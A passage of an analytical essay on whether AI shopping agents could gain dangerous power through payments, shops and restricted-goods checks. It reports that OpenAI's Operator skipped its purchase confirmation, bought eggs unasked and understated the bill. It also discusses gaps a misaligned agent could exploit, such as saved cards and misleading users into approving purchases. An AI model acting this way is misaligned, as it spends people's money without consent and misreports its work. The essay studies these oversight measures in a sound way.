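The Random Darknet Shopper is a better test because some of its purchases were illegal, and a seller posted ecstasy to an art gallery without knowing or caring that a program had placed the order. But this is a single case from a market full of people who had already decided to sell such things. The postal workers could have refused to carry the drugs, but they presumably couldn't see what was in the envelope. The prosecutor did know, but stepped in only after the pills had arrived and the exhibition had ended. So the dependence version holds up where someone who can stop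 an order sees what it is for early enough to stop it. Lee's hypothetical robot factory fits that condition much better than a parcel does.

Grocery orders do little to answer the insufficiency version of the objection, which says that software can't do enough through ordinary channels to cause a catastrophe. Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and still expected it to fail. eMarketer forecasts that purchases by agents in the United States in 2026 will total about a seven-hundredth of that, and the money belongs to millions of separate users who mostly want ordinary things. Lee also considered a plan that looks more like a stream of small orders, in which the AI pays people to set up secret workshops all over the world. He thought this might produce a lot of small arms, but that a global war would need heavier equipment and larger factories, which people would notice.

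Paying people is only one of the channels Yudkowsky and Soares list. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they add that an AI could take over robots by hacking or by manipulating people, and that today's robots seem to be limited more by their software than by their hardware. Shopping orders are good evidence that the payment channel works for cheap, legal goods that nobody minds selling, but they aren't evidence about robots or a biology laboratory. To challenge Lee's argument, they would have to show that an agent could get dangerous goods, or combine thousands of harmless orders into a dangerous project without anyone noticing, and they show neither.

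## Who gives an agent the authority to spend?

The argument from shopping orders is about software with access to money, and so far people have nearly always provided that access. Payment is therefore a good place to look for the refusals that the dependence version relies on. Grace expected an AI system's power to depend on what people let it do. Spending their money is one of the more useful things they can permit, though they can also give this permission by accident.

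### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post asked OpenAI's Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. He was only asking about prices. Operator needed him to log in to grocery delivery services so it could search them. In his account, which the NZ Herald republished, Fowler says he didn't think at the time about the credit cards he had saved with those services.

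Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit-card app alerted him that he had just bought something on Instacart.

The bill came to $31.43. The eggs cost $13.19, more than twice the Mercato price. The rest was a $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag. Operator turned down an Instacart membership. It told Fowler that the total was $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees.

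The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* dates the purchase to 7 February 2025 and has an automated label that lists the cause as a lack of capability or robustness. The label is probably right, since nothing in Fowler's story suggests that Operator had aims of its own, and buying him eggs would do little to advance any hidden ones.

OpenAI had meant Operator to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that it was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The word "occasionally" suggests that Operator had skipped confirmation more than once. OpenAI also promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests.

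Operator kept Fowler's passwords private by having him take over its browser to type them in, and it stopped recording while he did. But once he had logged in, Operator didn't need them to buy anything, because Instacart already had his card and could charge it for an order from his account.

The later checks were unlikely to catch the mistake. Instacart received an ordinary grocery order from a real customer, the bank saw a small charge, and the courier had a carton of eggs to deliver. Only Fowler knew he hadn't asked for them. The only check that could have stopped the order was the purchase approval, which depended on Operator requesting it.

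### Paying with ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI has since tied payment more closely to approval. Instant Checkout, the ChatGPT shopping feature it launched in September 2025, required users to tap "Buy" and confirm the order, shipping and payment details. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the payment token worked only once, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date. OpenAI retired the feature in March 2026. According to *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026), the feature was prone to errors, and few merchants adopted it because OpenAI charged them 4% of each sale.

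ChatGPT Wallet followed on 13 November 2026. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and it works through the company's Dots agents. Suppose the user who wanted lentil soup pays for the ingredients with it. The purchase goes as follows:

1. She adds a card once. She enters it in a secure form, never in the chat itself, and her bank may ask her to verify it, according to Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card*.
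2. The agent fills the basket and prepares the checkout. She sees the shop, the items, the total and the card, along with any shipping or recurring-payment terms.
3. She approves the purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. This creates a record of what she allowed the agent to buy.
4. The card network issues a payment token, which has its own card number, security code and expiry date.
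5. The shop charges the token through its usual checkout, and the charge lands on her real card. Her bank can still decline it.

Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details, as Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026) explains. OpenAI describes the token as specific to one purchase, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*, so it should be useless to a thief who gets it afterwards.

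The order of the steps matters more than hiding the card number. The network issues the token only after the user approves, so until then the agent has nothing in the Wallet to pay with. Hiding the number would not have protected Fowler, because Operator didn't need it to use his saved card, which was available as soon as he logged in.

Her approval also doesn't guarantee that the lentils will arrive. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports OpenAI's caution that approving a payment does not necessarily mean an order has been placed, so she should look for the shop's confirmation. The shop's fraud software may reject the purchase even if she and her bank have approved it. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, notes that retailers who set up defences to stop automated checkouts now have to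 tell wanted bots from unwanted ones, which is a problem of recognising agents rather than of payment.

OpenAI currently limits the Wallet to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States who have a US billing address and an eligible US card. Chase customers must be the primary account holder, and nobody can add a virtual card, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex*. These conditions make a Wallet purchase fairly easy to trace, because a bank has normally checked the cardholder's identity.

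The fingerprint shows that she approved the purchase, but she may not have read the screen. The bank can't check the order for her, because a card charge normally includes the amount and the shop's name but no list of the goods. If the agent has put 40 tins of lentils in the basket instead of four, only she knows that this is wrong. A recurring payment deserves an even closer look, because a single approval may commit her to months of charges.

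### Permission in advance

Users currently have to approve each purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects them eventually to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by setting spending limits, purchase categories or time periods. Business Today says users can already set spending limits, but Hindustan Times and Asianet Newsable both report that the first release doesn't include them.

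Visa and OpenAI had described a similar plan in June 2026, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Users would set spending caps, restrict the agent to certain merchants and decide which purchases need approval. Visa would handle fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after a dispute). The companies gave no launch date and announced no product. OpenAI's Wallet, released five months later, is stricter because a person has to approve every purchase.

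Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, told Ortutay and Sweet that most agents will at first ask the customer to approve each purchase. He expects people to relax that requirement over time. After a thousand approvals, the agent might say, "Do you want me to just not check?"

Many people will probably give standing permission this way, and for groceries that may be reasonable. A thousand correct orders are good evidence that the next one will be correct, but weak evidence that the agent shares its user's aims.

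Walmart plans to offer both arrangements. On 21 October 2026 it announced Agent Profiles, which let customers register each AI assistant as a separate profile in their Walmart account. A customer can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy on its own up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. The agent's purchases appear separately from the customer's own, and the customer can delete the profile at any time. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reported that the profiles would launch within the next month, but it is unclear whether they had launched by the end of November.

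Walmart compares authorising an agent to spend to adding an authorised user to a credit card. The account holder gets the bill in both cases, but the comparison is otherwise weaker. The account holder can ask an authorised user about a strange purchase, and that person may be embarrassed by the question. An agent can also explain a purchase, but the account holder has less reason to believe that the explanation is the real reason the agent made it.

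Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for agent payments. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. If the user is present, she can sign the final basket and price. If she expects to be away, she can instead sign conditions, such as a maximum price, and let the agent buy something that meets them. The signature lets other companies check who issued the mandate and whether anyone has altered it.

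A mandate can therefore show a shop or a bank what the user agreed to. Walmart's limit applies only at Walmart, whereas a mandate sent with the order could apply the same conditions at any shop that supports the protocol, but not at others.

| Arrangement | What the user approves | Who can stop the spending | What the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet | Each purchase | The user, by not approving; the bank, by declining | The total on the approval screen |
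| Walmart Agent Profile with a spending limit | One agent's purchases at Walmart | The customer, by deleting the profile | The limit, possibly more than once |
| Visa and OpenAI's plan | Spending within set limits | Presumably the user, by withdrawing permission; the bank, by declining | The spending cap |
| AP2 mandate signed in advance | A purchase that meets set conditions | Depends on the company that runs the user's wallet | The maximum price in the mandate |

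### What a $200 limit allows

Suppose a customer gives an agent a $200 limit and it starts buying things she doesn't want. She finds out 30 days later, when she reads her card statement, and immediately withdraws permission. How much has she lost?

If the $200 is a total, she has lost at most $200. If it is a weekly limit that resets on days 1, 8, 15, 22 and 29, the agent could have spent up to $1,000. If it applies to each order and the agent places one order a day, it could have spent up to $6,000. In general, the most she can lose is the limit multiplied by the number of times the agent can use it in full before she stops it. The Straits Times' report gives Walmart's example amounts but no period, so the $200 could be any of these.

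How quickly she notices therefore matters as much as the limit. Fowler set no limit but lost only $31.43, partly because his card app alerted him within minutes. With a similar alert, the customer with the weekly limit might lose $200 or less, rather than $1,000. A separate list of the agent's purchases, like the one Walmart plans, would make the problem easier to spot, but only if she looks at it.

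A spending limit is also a poor guide to the kind of harm an agent can do. A $200 limit would cover about one average Muse order, or five soups at $40 each, which leaves plenty of room for an ordinary mistake. The limit restricts how much the agent spends, while a merchant or category restriction narrows what it can buy. None of these settings checks the agent's reason for buying an item.

### Who pays for the agent's mistakes

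Some mistakes are easy to settle because it doesn't matter that an agent placed the order. If the shop sends a broken jar, the customer can still ask for a refund. The shop remains responsible for returns and customer service, and the Wallet keeps the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items.

A disputed purchase is harder to resolve when the agent makes a mistake but the shop doesn't. Forestell says that Visa will apply essentially the same rules to agents' purchases as to others, asking whether the consumer intended to buy and whether the merchant processed the order correctly. Fowler didn't intend to buy eggs, so he would have a good case. But Instacart sent what Operator ordered, so a refund would make Instacart or its partners pay for OpenAI's mistake.

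An agent that buys a television with the wrong video format raises a different problem. The customer did intend to buy a television, and the shop sent the one ordered. Forestell acknowledges that the rules might change when both sides acted properly but "something happened in the middle". Visa is sensibly changing its tokens and the data it collects to prevent such cases, but those changes don't settle who should pay when an agent still buys the wrong thing.

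Existing American law doesn't fit these purchases well. Under the federal Truth in Lending Act, a credit-card holder owes no more than $50 for unauthorised use. The Act defines this as use by another person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. Operator isn't a person, Fowler had logged it in himself, and he received the dozen eggs it bought. Congress clearly didn't write the definition with software in mind, though a court might still side with a customer in his position.

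UNCITRAL's model law doesn't settle the matter either, since it leaves liability to other law. Kahn (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, reports on a panel at which Courtney Robinson, head of policy at the open-finance company Akoya, said liability was "wide open right now" and companies were negotiating it with one another. There was no standard for purchases the user hadn't intended. Melissa Bridgeford, who runs a shopping-agent company, said the industry hadn't agreed on fraud, refunds or returns either.

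Another panellist, Ben Leventhal of the restaurant rewards company Blackbird Labs, expected merchants to bear the risk of fraud for now, as they do in most online card purchases. Merchants can try to shift some of this risk through their terms and conditions. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced new AI agent terms along with the profiles. But Matt Maher, who runs the research firm M7 Innovations, doubted that such terms would stop customers from complaining to merchants. If his agent bought him a blazer he didn't want from the Gap, he said, he would probably still complain to the Gap and expect a refund, especially as a loyal customer.

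For cheap goods, I expect Maher's point to matter more than the law. A shop that wants to keep a customer may refund a $30 item without much argument, whoever chose it. An easy refund is much less likely for an expensive holiday or perishable goods.

Proving what the user wanted can also be difficult. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives an example very close to Fowler's. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and it buys one anyway. The shop's records show an order from her account, the payment service's show a charge, and the AI company's show her instruction not to buy. All of these records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task she gave the agent.

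The shop may have had no way of knowing about her instruction. Websites often let an application act for a user by accepting an access token, which is data showing that the user gave the application permission, and is different from a payment token. She may have approved the access weeks ago, and the token can still permit a checkout today, even if today's task is only to search.

Luitel proposes turning each task into a signed record that shops and payment services can check. The user would see and approve rules such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase" before the agent starts, and the shop would compare any attempted purchase with them. A shop with this system would have refused the shirt order. AP2 covers part of this proposal because it can show what limits the user approved, but it doesn't specify who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its records.

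The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identify or develop standards for verifying that a user gave an agent authority. Luitel objects that the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence that connects one company's records to another's. NIST's draft paper from February 2026 begins with agents inside organisations, so standards for consumer agents that deal with outside shops may come later.

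Even perfect records would not settle who is liable when an agent chooses badly. As Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." A customer who signs a mandate for a television under $500 has clearly agreed to the price. Her signature doesn't settle whether she also agreed to bear the cost of a poor choice, unless the law or a contract defines what signing means.

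### Rules that don't depend on the model

A spending limit can be a rule that the model is trained to follow or a check that another system enforces. If the user types "spend no more than $40", a well-trained model will usually comply, but it could misread a delivery fee, as Operator misread its own bill, and place a $45 order. That order will go through if the typed instruction is the only limit, but if the card network has issued a token with a $40 maximum, it can reject the charge.

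The AI company's own software can enforce limits too, for example by blocking the payment page until the user confirms. This is a stronger safeguard than relying on the model, provided the software actually blocks the page. In Fowler's case, OpenAI said that "the model should default to asking for user input" in ambiguous situations, which suggests that the safeguard depended at least partly on the model's judgement, and Operator apparently judged that it could go ahead.

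An enforced check is a useful backup for an agent that makes mistakes, but it matters much more for a misaligned one. A trained rule works only as long as the model follows it, and a misaligned model may stop following it when the rule conflicts with its aims. A bank can decline a charge over the limit without knowing what the agent's aims are.

This is a point in favour of the dependence version. People can refuse in advance by setting a limit that software enforces, without having to suspect any particular order. The limit also works on an agent that is cleverer than they are, at least if the agent can't persuade them to raise it and the system that enforces it is secure.

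However, the fingerprint check covers only payments made through the Wallet. A user who pays for most things that way might also keep a card on file with a grocery service and leave her agent logged in there. The agent could then charge orders to that card without triggering the check. It would not need to be cunning to do this, and Fowler had set up much the same arrangement by accident.

Purchase approval is also only partly independent of the agent. The payment system can require the user's approval before any money moves, but it can't detect whether the agent misled her. The agent may have chosen the items, described their merits and left out cheaper alternatives, so a user who trusts its advice may approve something she would have refused with better information.

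Money held outside card accounts may lack some of these checks. The Random Darknet Shopper paid in Bitcoin, which has no card issuer to decline a suspicious charge or reverse it after a dispute. The program's main financial limit was the budget the artists gave it. Payment checks therefore offer more protection against a misaligned agent that spends through its user's card than against one with its own funds.

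## How do shops check who is ordering?

A shop can still refuse an order after the user has approved it and her bank has accepted the charge. A shop can lose both the goods and the payment when someone uses a stolen card, so shops were screening online customers long before shopping agents existed. An agent's order goes through the same screening. Some shops have also begun to check for a digital signature from the company that runs the agent.

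| Check | What it ties the order to | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Account login | A customer account | Who or what is using the account |
| Bot blocking | A type of software, sometimes a particular agent | Who the software is working for |
| Fraud scoring | A card, a device and a history of orders | What the goods are for |
| Bank's identity check | A real person or firm | Who or what chose the goods |
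| Signed request | The company behind the agent | The agent's aims |

### Accounts, cards and fraud scores

A login shows that a visitor has access to an account, but not who the visitor is or whether it is a person. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a paper on verifying agents online, points out that automated programs can also use valid credentials. Meta designed Muse to use a customer's login in this way. Meta announced at launch that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity", according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). A shop's records therefore show an ordinary visit by the customer.

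The bank usually provides the link between an order and a real person. Before an American bank opens an account, it must collect the customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and take reasonable steps to verify them. The shop never sees these details, but investigators can trace a charge from the shop to the bank and from the bank to a name. An AI system has no date of birth or identification number, so it can only use an ordinary bank account that a person or firm has opened. But the account holder may have passed the identity check years before the agent existed, and may not know what it has ordered.

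Fraud scoring estimates how likely an order is to end in a loss for the shop. Software compares the order with the account's history and checks the card, the device, the delivery address and the time between orders. Lentils and onions ordered from the user's usual phone to her usual address will probably look safe, but if someone orders five games consoles from an unfamiliar device to a new address, the shop may refuse the order or have an employee check it.

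An honest agent can look suspicious because of how it connects. Each user's Muse works from its own cloud computer, which a shop may well treat as an unfamiliar device. OpenAI is working with Forter, Riskified and two other fraud-prevention companies on ChatGPT Wallet, partly to reduce unjustified refusals, according to Journal du Net's *OpenAI dévoile ChatGPT Wallet aux abonnés ChatGPT Pro américains* (2026). This suggests that shops and banks do refuse honest agents, but nobody seems to have published independent figures on how often this happens or how often agents' orders are fraudulent.

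The available figures don't measure how well shops check who is ordering. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that, by Visa's own data, the company prevented $40 billion of fraud between October 2022 and September 2023. That total covers every kind of fraud, predates consumer shopping agents, and leaves out how many honest customers Visa's systems turned away.

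Fraud scoring is the most likely of these checks to detect a misaligned agent, because it tests whether an order is normal for the customer. But shops use it to avoid losing money. If an agent bought strange goods and nobody disputed the charge, the shop would lose nothing, and software trained on past fraud would be unlikely to flag the next order like it.

### Telling agents from people

Shops also try to work out whether a visitor is a program. The mildest method is robots.txt, a file that lists the programs a shop wants to keep off its website. Those programs can ignore it. A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easier for people than for programs. Fingerprinting compares details of the visitor's connection, browser and behaviour with those of known programs.

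*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLM agents by prompting them to visit decoy websites, most of which were protected by common defences. Some agents got past every defence, but fingerprinting could distinguish all six from people and from one another. Agents with features meant to hide them were often easier to detect.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded how seven agents and 56 students typed, scrolled and used the mouse while booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum on a decoy website. People moved the pointer across the page, for example, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the place they clicked. A program trained on these differences scored 0.9994 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed agents and false alarms.

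That score probably overstates how well the method works. When Wang and colleagues tested the program on a type of task it hadn't seen in training, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, although adding details of the browser brought it back above 0.93. They didn't test it on unfamiliar agents, and university students are not typical of all shoppers. Wang and colleagues expect agents to behave more like people over time and detectors to need subtler signs.

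Ordinary websites may do much worse. Many use the security company Cloudflare, whose free bot-management service, with its blocking options switched on, stopped only one of the seven agents tested, Meta's Manus. Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of known bots, so the service probably recognised it because it had identified itself. If so, the service blocked the only agent that was open about what it was, which gives the developers of the other six little reason to make their agents identify themselves.

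Even a very good detector could flag more people than agents, because agents are still rare. Suppose a shop gets 100,000 orders and agents place 0.4% of them, Bain's estimate for e-commerce worldwide. A detector that catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people would flag 396 agent orders and 996 human ones. More than 70% of the flagged orders would come from people doing their own shopping.

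Shops also block agents they want to admit. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Walmart's checks that visitors are human interrupted Muse, even though Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners. Walmart says it didn't intend this. The property site Zillow has acknowledged a similar problem with its defences against data collection.

### How an agent signs a request

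A shop has less need to guess if the agent can prove where it comes from. Web Bot Auth is a proposed technical standard for doing this, which Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out in a draft in September. OpenAI's guidance for merchants recommends that they use it to recognise agents' signed requests, so that their firewalls don't block them by accident. If the agent buying the soup ingredients used such a system, a visit to the shop would go roughly as follows:

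1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other in an online directory. Anyone can use the published key to check a signature, but only the secret key can make one.
2. The agent's software signs its request to the shop with the secret key, and tells the shop where to find the directory.
3. The shop, or a security company working for it, checks the signature against the published key. A match shows that someone with the secret key signed the request, and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.
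4. The shop checks that the signature hasn't expired and that it hasn't seen the same one recently, which stops anyone from reusing a copied request.
5. The shop applies its own policy. It might let the agent search the catalogue but not buy, for example, or turn it away altogether.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, adds a vetting step (Visa, 2025). Visa examines each agent before approving it and issuing a key, so a shop that receives a valid signature knows the agent has met Visa's standards. Mastercard keeps a similar registry of certified agents. Mastercard tells merchants that they can trust these agents, but also that the merchants' own fraud protections remain active.

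The request also carries a label that states whether the agent has come to browse or to pay, as Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* explains. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* is probably referring to this label when it mentions "validating an agent's intent". The label doesn't tell the shop why the agent wants the goods.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) compares Web Bot Auth to a passport for agents. The comparison fits because a passport shows which country issued it, but not what its holder plans to do. If an AI company's model were misaligned, its requests would still carry valid signatures. The signature also doesn't prove that a model wrote the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* notes that a simple scripted program can use an agent's identity too.

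After something has gone wrong, a shop can still use the signature to identify which company to contact, and it can refuse everything signed with that company's key while the company investigates. Refusing everything would also shut out thousands of customers whose agents were working properly, so a shop would probably want good evidence first.

The main weakness of signed requests is that signing is voluntary. About six months before OpenAI released its guidance for merchants, Wang and colleagues listed four agents that didn't take part in Web Bot Auth, including Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's own Atlas. A shop that wants to refuse all unsigned software still has to guess whether an unsigned request comes from software or a person.

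### Walmart's gateway and Amazon's block

Walmart and Amazon, the two best-known American retailers to face this problem, have dealt with it in opposite ways.

Walmart's Agent Gateway lets approved agents search for products and buy them through a direct connection to Walmart's systems. Channel NewsAsia's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse among the assistants the gateway is for. When an agent first buys something through the gateway, the customer has to link the agent to her Walmart account through an Agent Profile, so Walmart can tie each order to her and to a particular agent.

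Walmart's terms also bar agents from seeing payment details, using information that the task doesn't require, or going beyond what the buyer intended, according to UA.News' *Walmart launches Agent Gateway for shopping via AI agents*. Walmart says it will block agents that break these rules. It can enforce the first by never sending those details to agents. The rule on intent is much harder to enforce, because Walmart would probably learn of a breach only when a customer complained. Its usual returns procedure would then apply.

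Home Depot will admit agents that identify both themselves and the customer they act for, and it is discussing with Meta how Muse should do so, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026).

*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, and Meta declined. On the night of 20 September, twelve days after Muse's launch, Amazon began showing Muse users a notice that the agent violated Amazon's terms of use. Amazon complained that Meta had never told it Muse would visit the site, that Muse didn't identify itself, and that it appeared to store customers' credentials.

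The first two complaints fit Meta's description of Muse. The third is harder to judge. Search Engine Journal found that Amazon had published no evidence of a security problem, and nobody seems to have independently checked Meta's claim that the credentials stay on the user's cloud computer and are never passed to the model.

Amazon bars 99 named agents in its robots.txt file, but Meta had published no name for Muse that Amazon could add. Amazon recognised Muse anyway and hasn't explained how. Its legal options had narrowed in August, when a federal appeals court threw out an order Amazon had won in its suit against Perplexity. The court ruled that the shopper is the one visiting the site, but the suit continues.

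### Do commercial blocks make anyone safer?

Amazon has commercial reasons to keep outside agents away. It made more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, and much of that depends on people looking at sponsored products as they browse. It also has its own shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping. Cloudflare's default settings are also tied to advertising. Engadget reports that since 15 September, sites new to Cloudflare have blocked agents on pages with adverts unless the owner changes the setting. This default would not block agents from a page that sells something dangerous but has no adverts.

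Still, a block can make people safer even if safety wasn't the reason for it. A blocked agent can't use Amazon to do harm, and Amazon can block it without knowing what it is trying to do. Amazon also showed that a large shop can identify one company's agent, even one that doesn't identify itself, and shut it out within two weeks of its launch. That ability would be valuable if an agent began to behave dangerously. The block is good evidence for the dependence version of the objection, because Amazon successfully refused to serve an agent.

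But the block covers only one shop. A user who wants headphones can send Muse to Best Buy instead, as Reuters did, and a misaligned agent could presumably do the same. When many shops sell the same goods, a block mostly moves the sale to another shop unless the shops coordinate.

A block imposed for commercial reasons also lasts only as long as those reasons do. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that he expects the company to work with outside agents eventually, according to The Daily Upside. If Amazon found a way to earn as much from agents as from sponsored listings, it could open its site to them without learning anything new about their safety. In the meantime, the block wouldn't apply to Amazon's own agent, which could be misaligned too.

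If a shop treats agents as ordinary customers, it can't tell whether a customer or her software made a purchase that went wrong. The customer may also be blamed for what the agent did. JPMorgan Chase's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, has warned that bank customers who give an agent their login details could be responsible if it does something they didn't want. Where it can, JPMorgan blocks agents that use shared logins to move money.

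More seriously, when agents look like ordinary customers, shops can't see what many copies of one agent are doing. Suppose a faulty update to a popular agent makes 10,000 users' agents order the same cleaning product on the same afternoon. The shop sees 10,000 households with good cards and normal addresses, and may order more stock. If the requests are signed, the shop can see that nearly all of the extra demand comes from one company's agents. It can then hold the orders and call the company, without needing to know whether the cause is a bug or a misaligned model. But if the orders were spread over a hundred shops, each would get only about a hundred extra, and none of them might notice.

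## Which goods can an agent not simply order?

An agent cannot simply order restricted goods. The sale of some depends on the buyer's age, licence, profession or stated use, and nobody may legally sell others. Pharmacies, wine merchants and laboratory suppliers were turning buyers away long before shopping agents existed, and a shop can refuse an order without knowing whether a person or an agent placed it.

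Several layers of checks keep these goods out of routine orders. For the argument about misaligned agents, the most important difference between the checks is whether they still work when the agent is dishonest.

| Layer | Who runs it | What it examines | Does it depend on the agent's honesty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage rules and refusals | The AI company | The request and the planned purchase | Mostly, unless separate software enforces the rules |
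| Catalogue and terms for agents | The shop | The item, and sometimes which agent is asking | The catalogue doesn't, but the terms partly do |
| Payment rules | Card networks and the shop's bank | The type of business | No |
| Age check at handover | The seller, through its courier | The person at the door | No |
| Licence checks and customer vetting | The specialist supplier | The buyer, the order and the stated use | Partly, because the agent may have written the stated use |

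### Rules that apply before delivery

AI companies publish rules about what people may use their agents for, and train their models to refuse requests that break those rules. If a user asks for something illegal and the model refuses, no order reaches a shop. This is useful against a malicious user when the model is well behaved but, as with spending limits, much less useful against a misaligned model unless separate software enforces the rule.

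An AI company that hosts a shopping service can also control what merchants offer there. OpenAI's *commerce policies* restrict several product categories in merchants' listings, including weapons, tobacco, nicotine and tools for covert surveillance. They also restrict alcoholic drinks above 0.5% alcohol by volume, which includes ordinary wine. Adults can legally buy wine, but OpenAI may find it easier to leave it out than to check everyone's age. An agent that visits a supermarket's own website sees the supermarket's catalogue instead, so the supermarket's rules matter more.

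The catalogue is a blunt but effective filter, since an agent can't buy what a shop doesn't stock. A shop with a separate connection for agents, like Walmart's gateway, could also show them a shorter catalogue than it shows people. Terms of use are weaker, because a ban on agents buying certain goods will stop a dishonest agent only if the shop's systems enforce it.

Card networks' rules apply to the merchant and don't involve the shopping agent. When a shop starts taking cards, its bank assigns it a four-digit category code based on what it mainly sells. The code doesn't identify the goods in each purchase, so a supermarket has the same code whether a customer buys wine or onions. The networks forbid illegal sales and require extra registration or monitoring for some kinds of business, such as online gambling and pharmacies. A bank can face penalties if a merchant it brings in breaks these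 rules, so it has a reason to check merchants before accepting them.

### A bottle of wine with the soup

Suppose the user who ordered ingredients for lentil soup also asks her agent for a bottle of red wine. In the United States she has to be 21 to buy it. The shop needs a licence to sell it, and states differ on whether and when anyone may deliver it.

The shop marks the wine as age-restricted in its catalogue. It may hide the bottle from customers in places where it can't deliver alcohol, or ask the customer to confirm her age before the wine goes in the basket. The agent may fill this in for her, as it fills in her address. The shop then has a statement about her age but no proof, so it keeps the order marked as age-restricted and verifies her age later.

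The payment step does little to verify that a buyer is old enough to buy alcohol. ChatGPT Wallet users must be at least 18, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, but wine buyers in the United States must be at least 21. The fingerprint check doesn't verify age either.

The mark then appears on the courier's phone with the delivery job. At the door, the courier has to ask for identification, check the date of birth and compare the photograph with the person who answers. Some delivery apps require the courier to scan the document before completing the order. The courier can't leave the wine on the step, and should refuse to give it to anyone obviously drunk. If no adult with identification comes to the door, the courier takes the wine back to the shop but can leave the lentils.

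The agent can enter a date of birth at checkout, but it can't show a driving licence at the door. The age check on delivery therefore works equally well whether the agent is honest, mistaken or misaligned. It also requires the user to take part in the delivery. If her agent bought lentils she hadn't asked for, the courier might leave them outside while she was at work. If it bought wine, she would have to come to the door, show her licence and accept the bottle to receive it, and she would probably question the order.

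By checking, the courier learns only that an adult is present, not who chose the wine or what it is for. The check also depends on the courier doing it, although a seller that could lose its licence has good reason to make sure of that.

### Buying from a laboratory supplier

A supermarket will sell to almost anyone who can pay, but a specialist laboratory supplier may sell only to organisations, have an employee approve each new account, deliver only to the organisation's own address, and ask for a licence or an explanation of what the goods are for. The law requires some of these checks for some goods, and suppliers add others themselves.

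A university laboratory that already has an account could still let an agent reorder gloves and pipette tips, and the supplier might not know or care that an agent placed the order. But an agent buying for someone the supplier doesn't know, with a credit card and a home address, would have trouble opening an account. The supplier may also want an institution to take responsibility for the order.

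Synthetic DNA is a well-documented example of a good that an agent can't simply order. A researcher sends the supplier a genetic sequence, and the supplier manufactures DNA to match. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how companies like his screen these orders. The supplier first looks for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other biological risks. If it finds one, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack says the screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue.

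*Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a guidance page from the US health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), similarly tells suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to verify that recipients are legitimate and to keep records. Suppliers can do both for any order, whether a person or an AI agent wrote it.

### The law on synthetic DNA

The United States doesn't yet have a federal law requiring every supplier to screen DNA orders, but it does have rules about what researchers may do with federal money.

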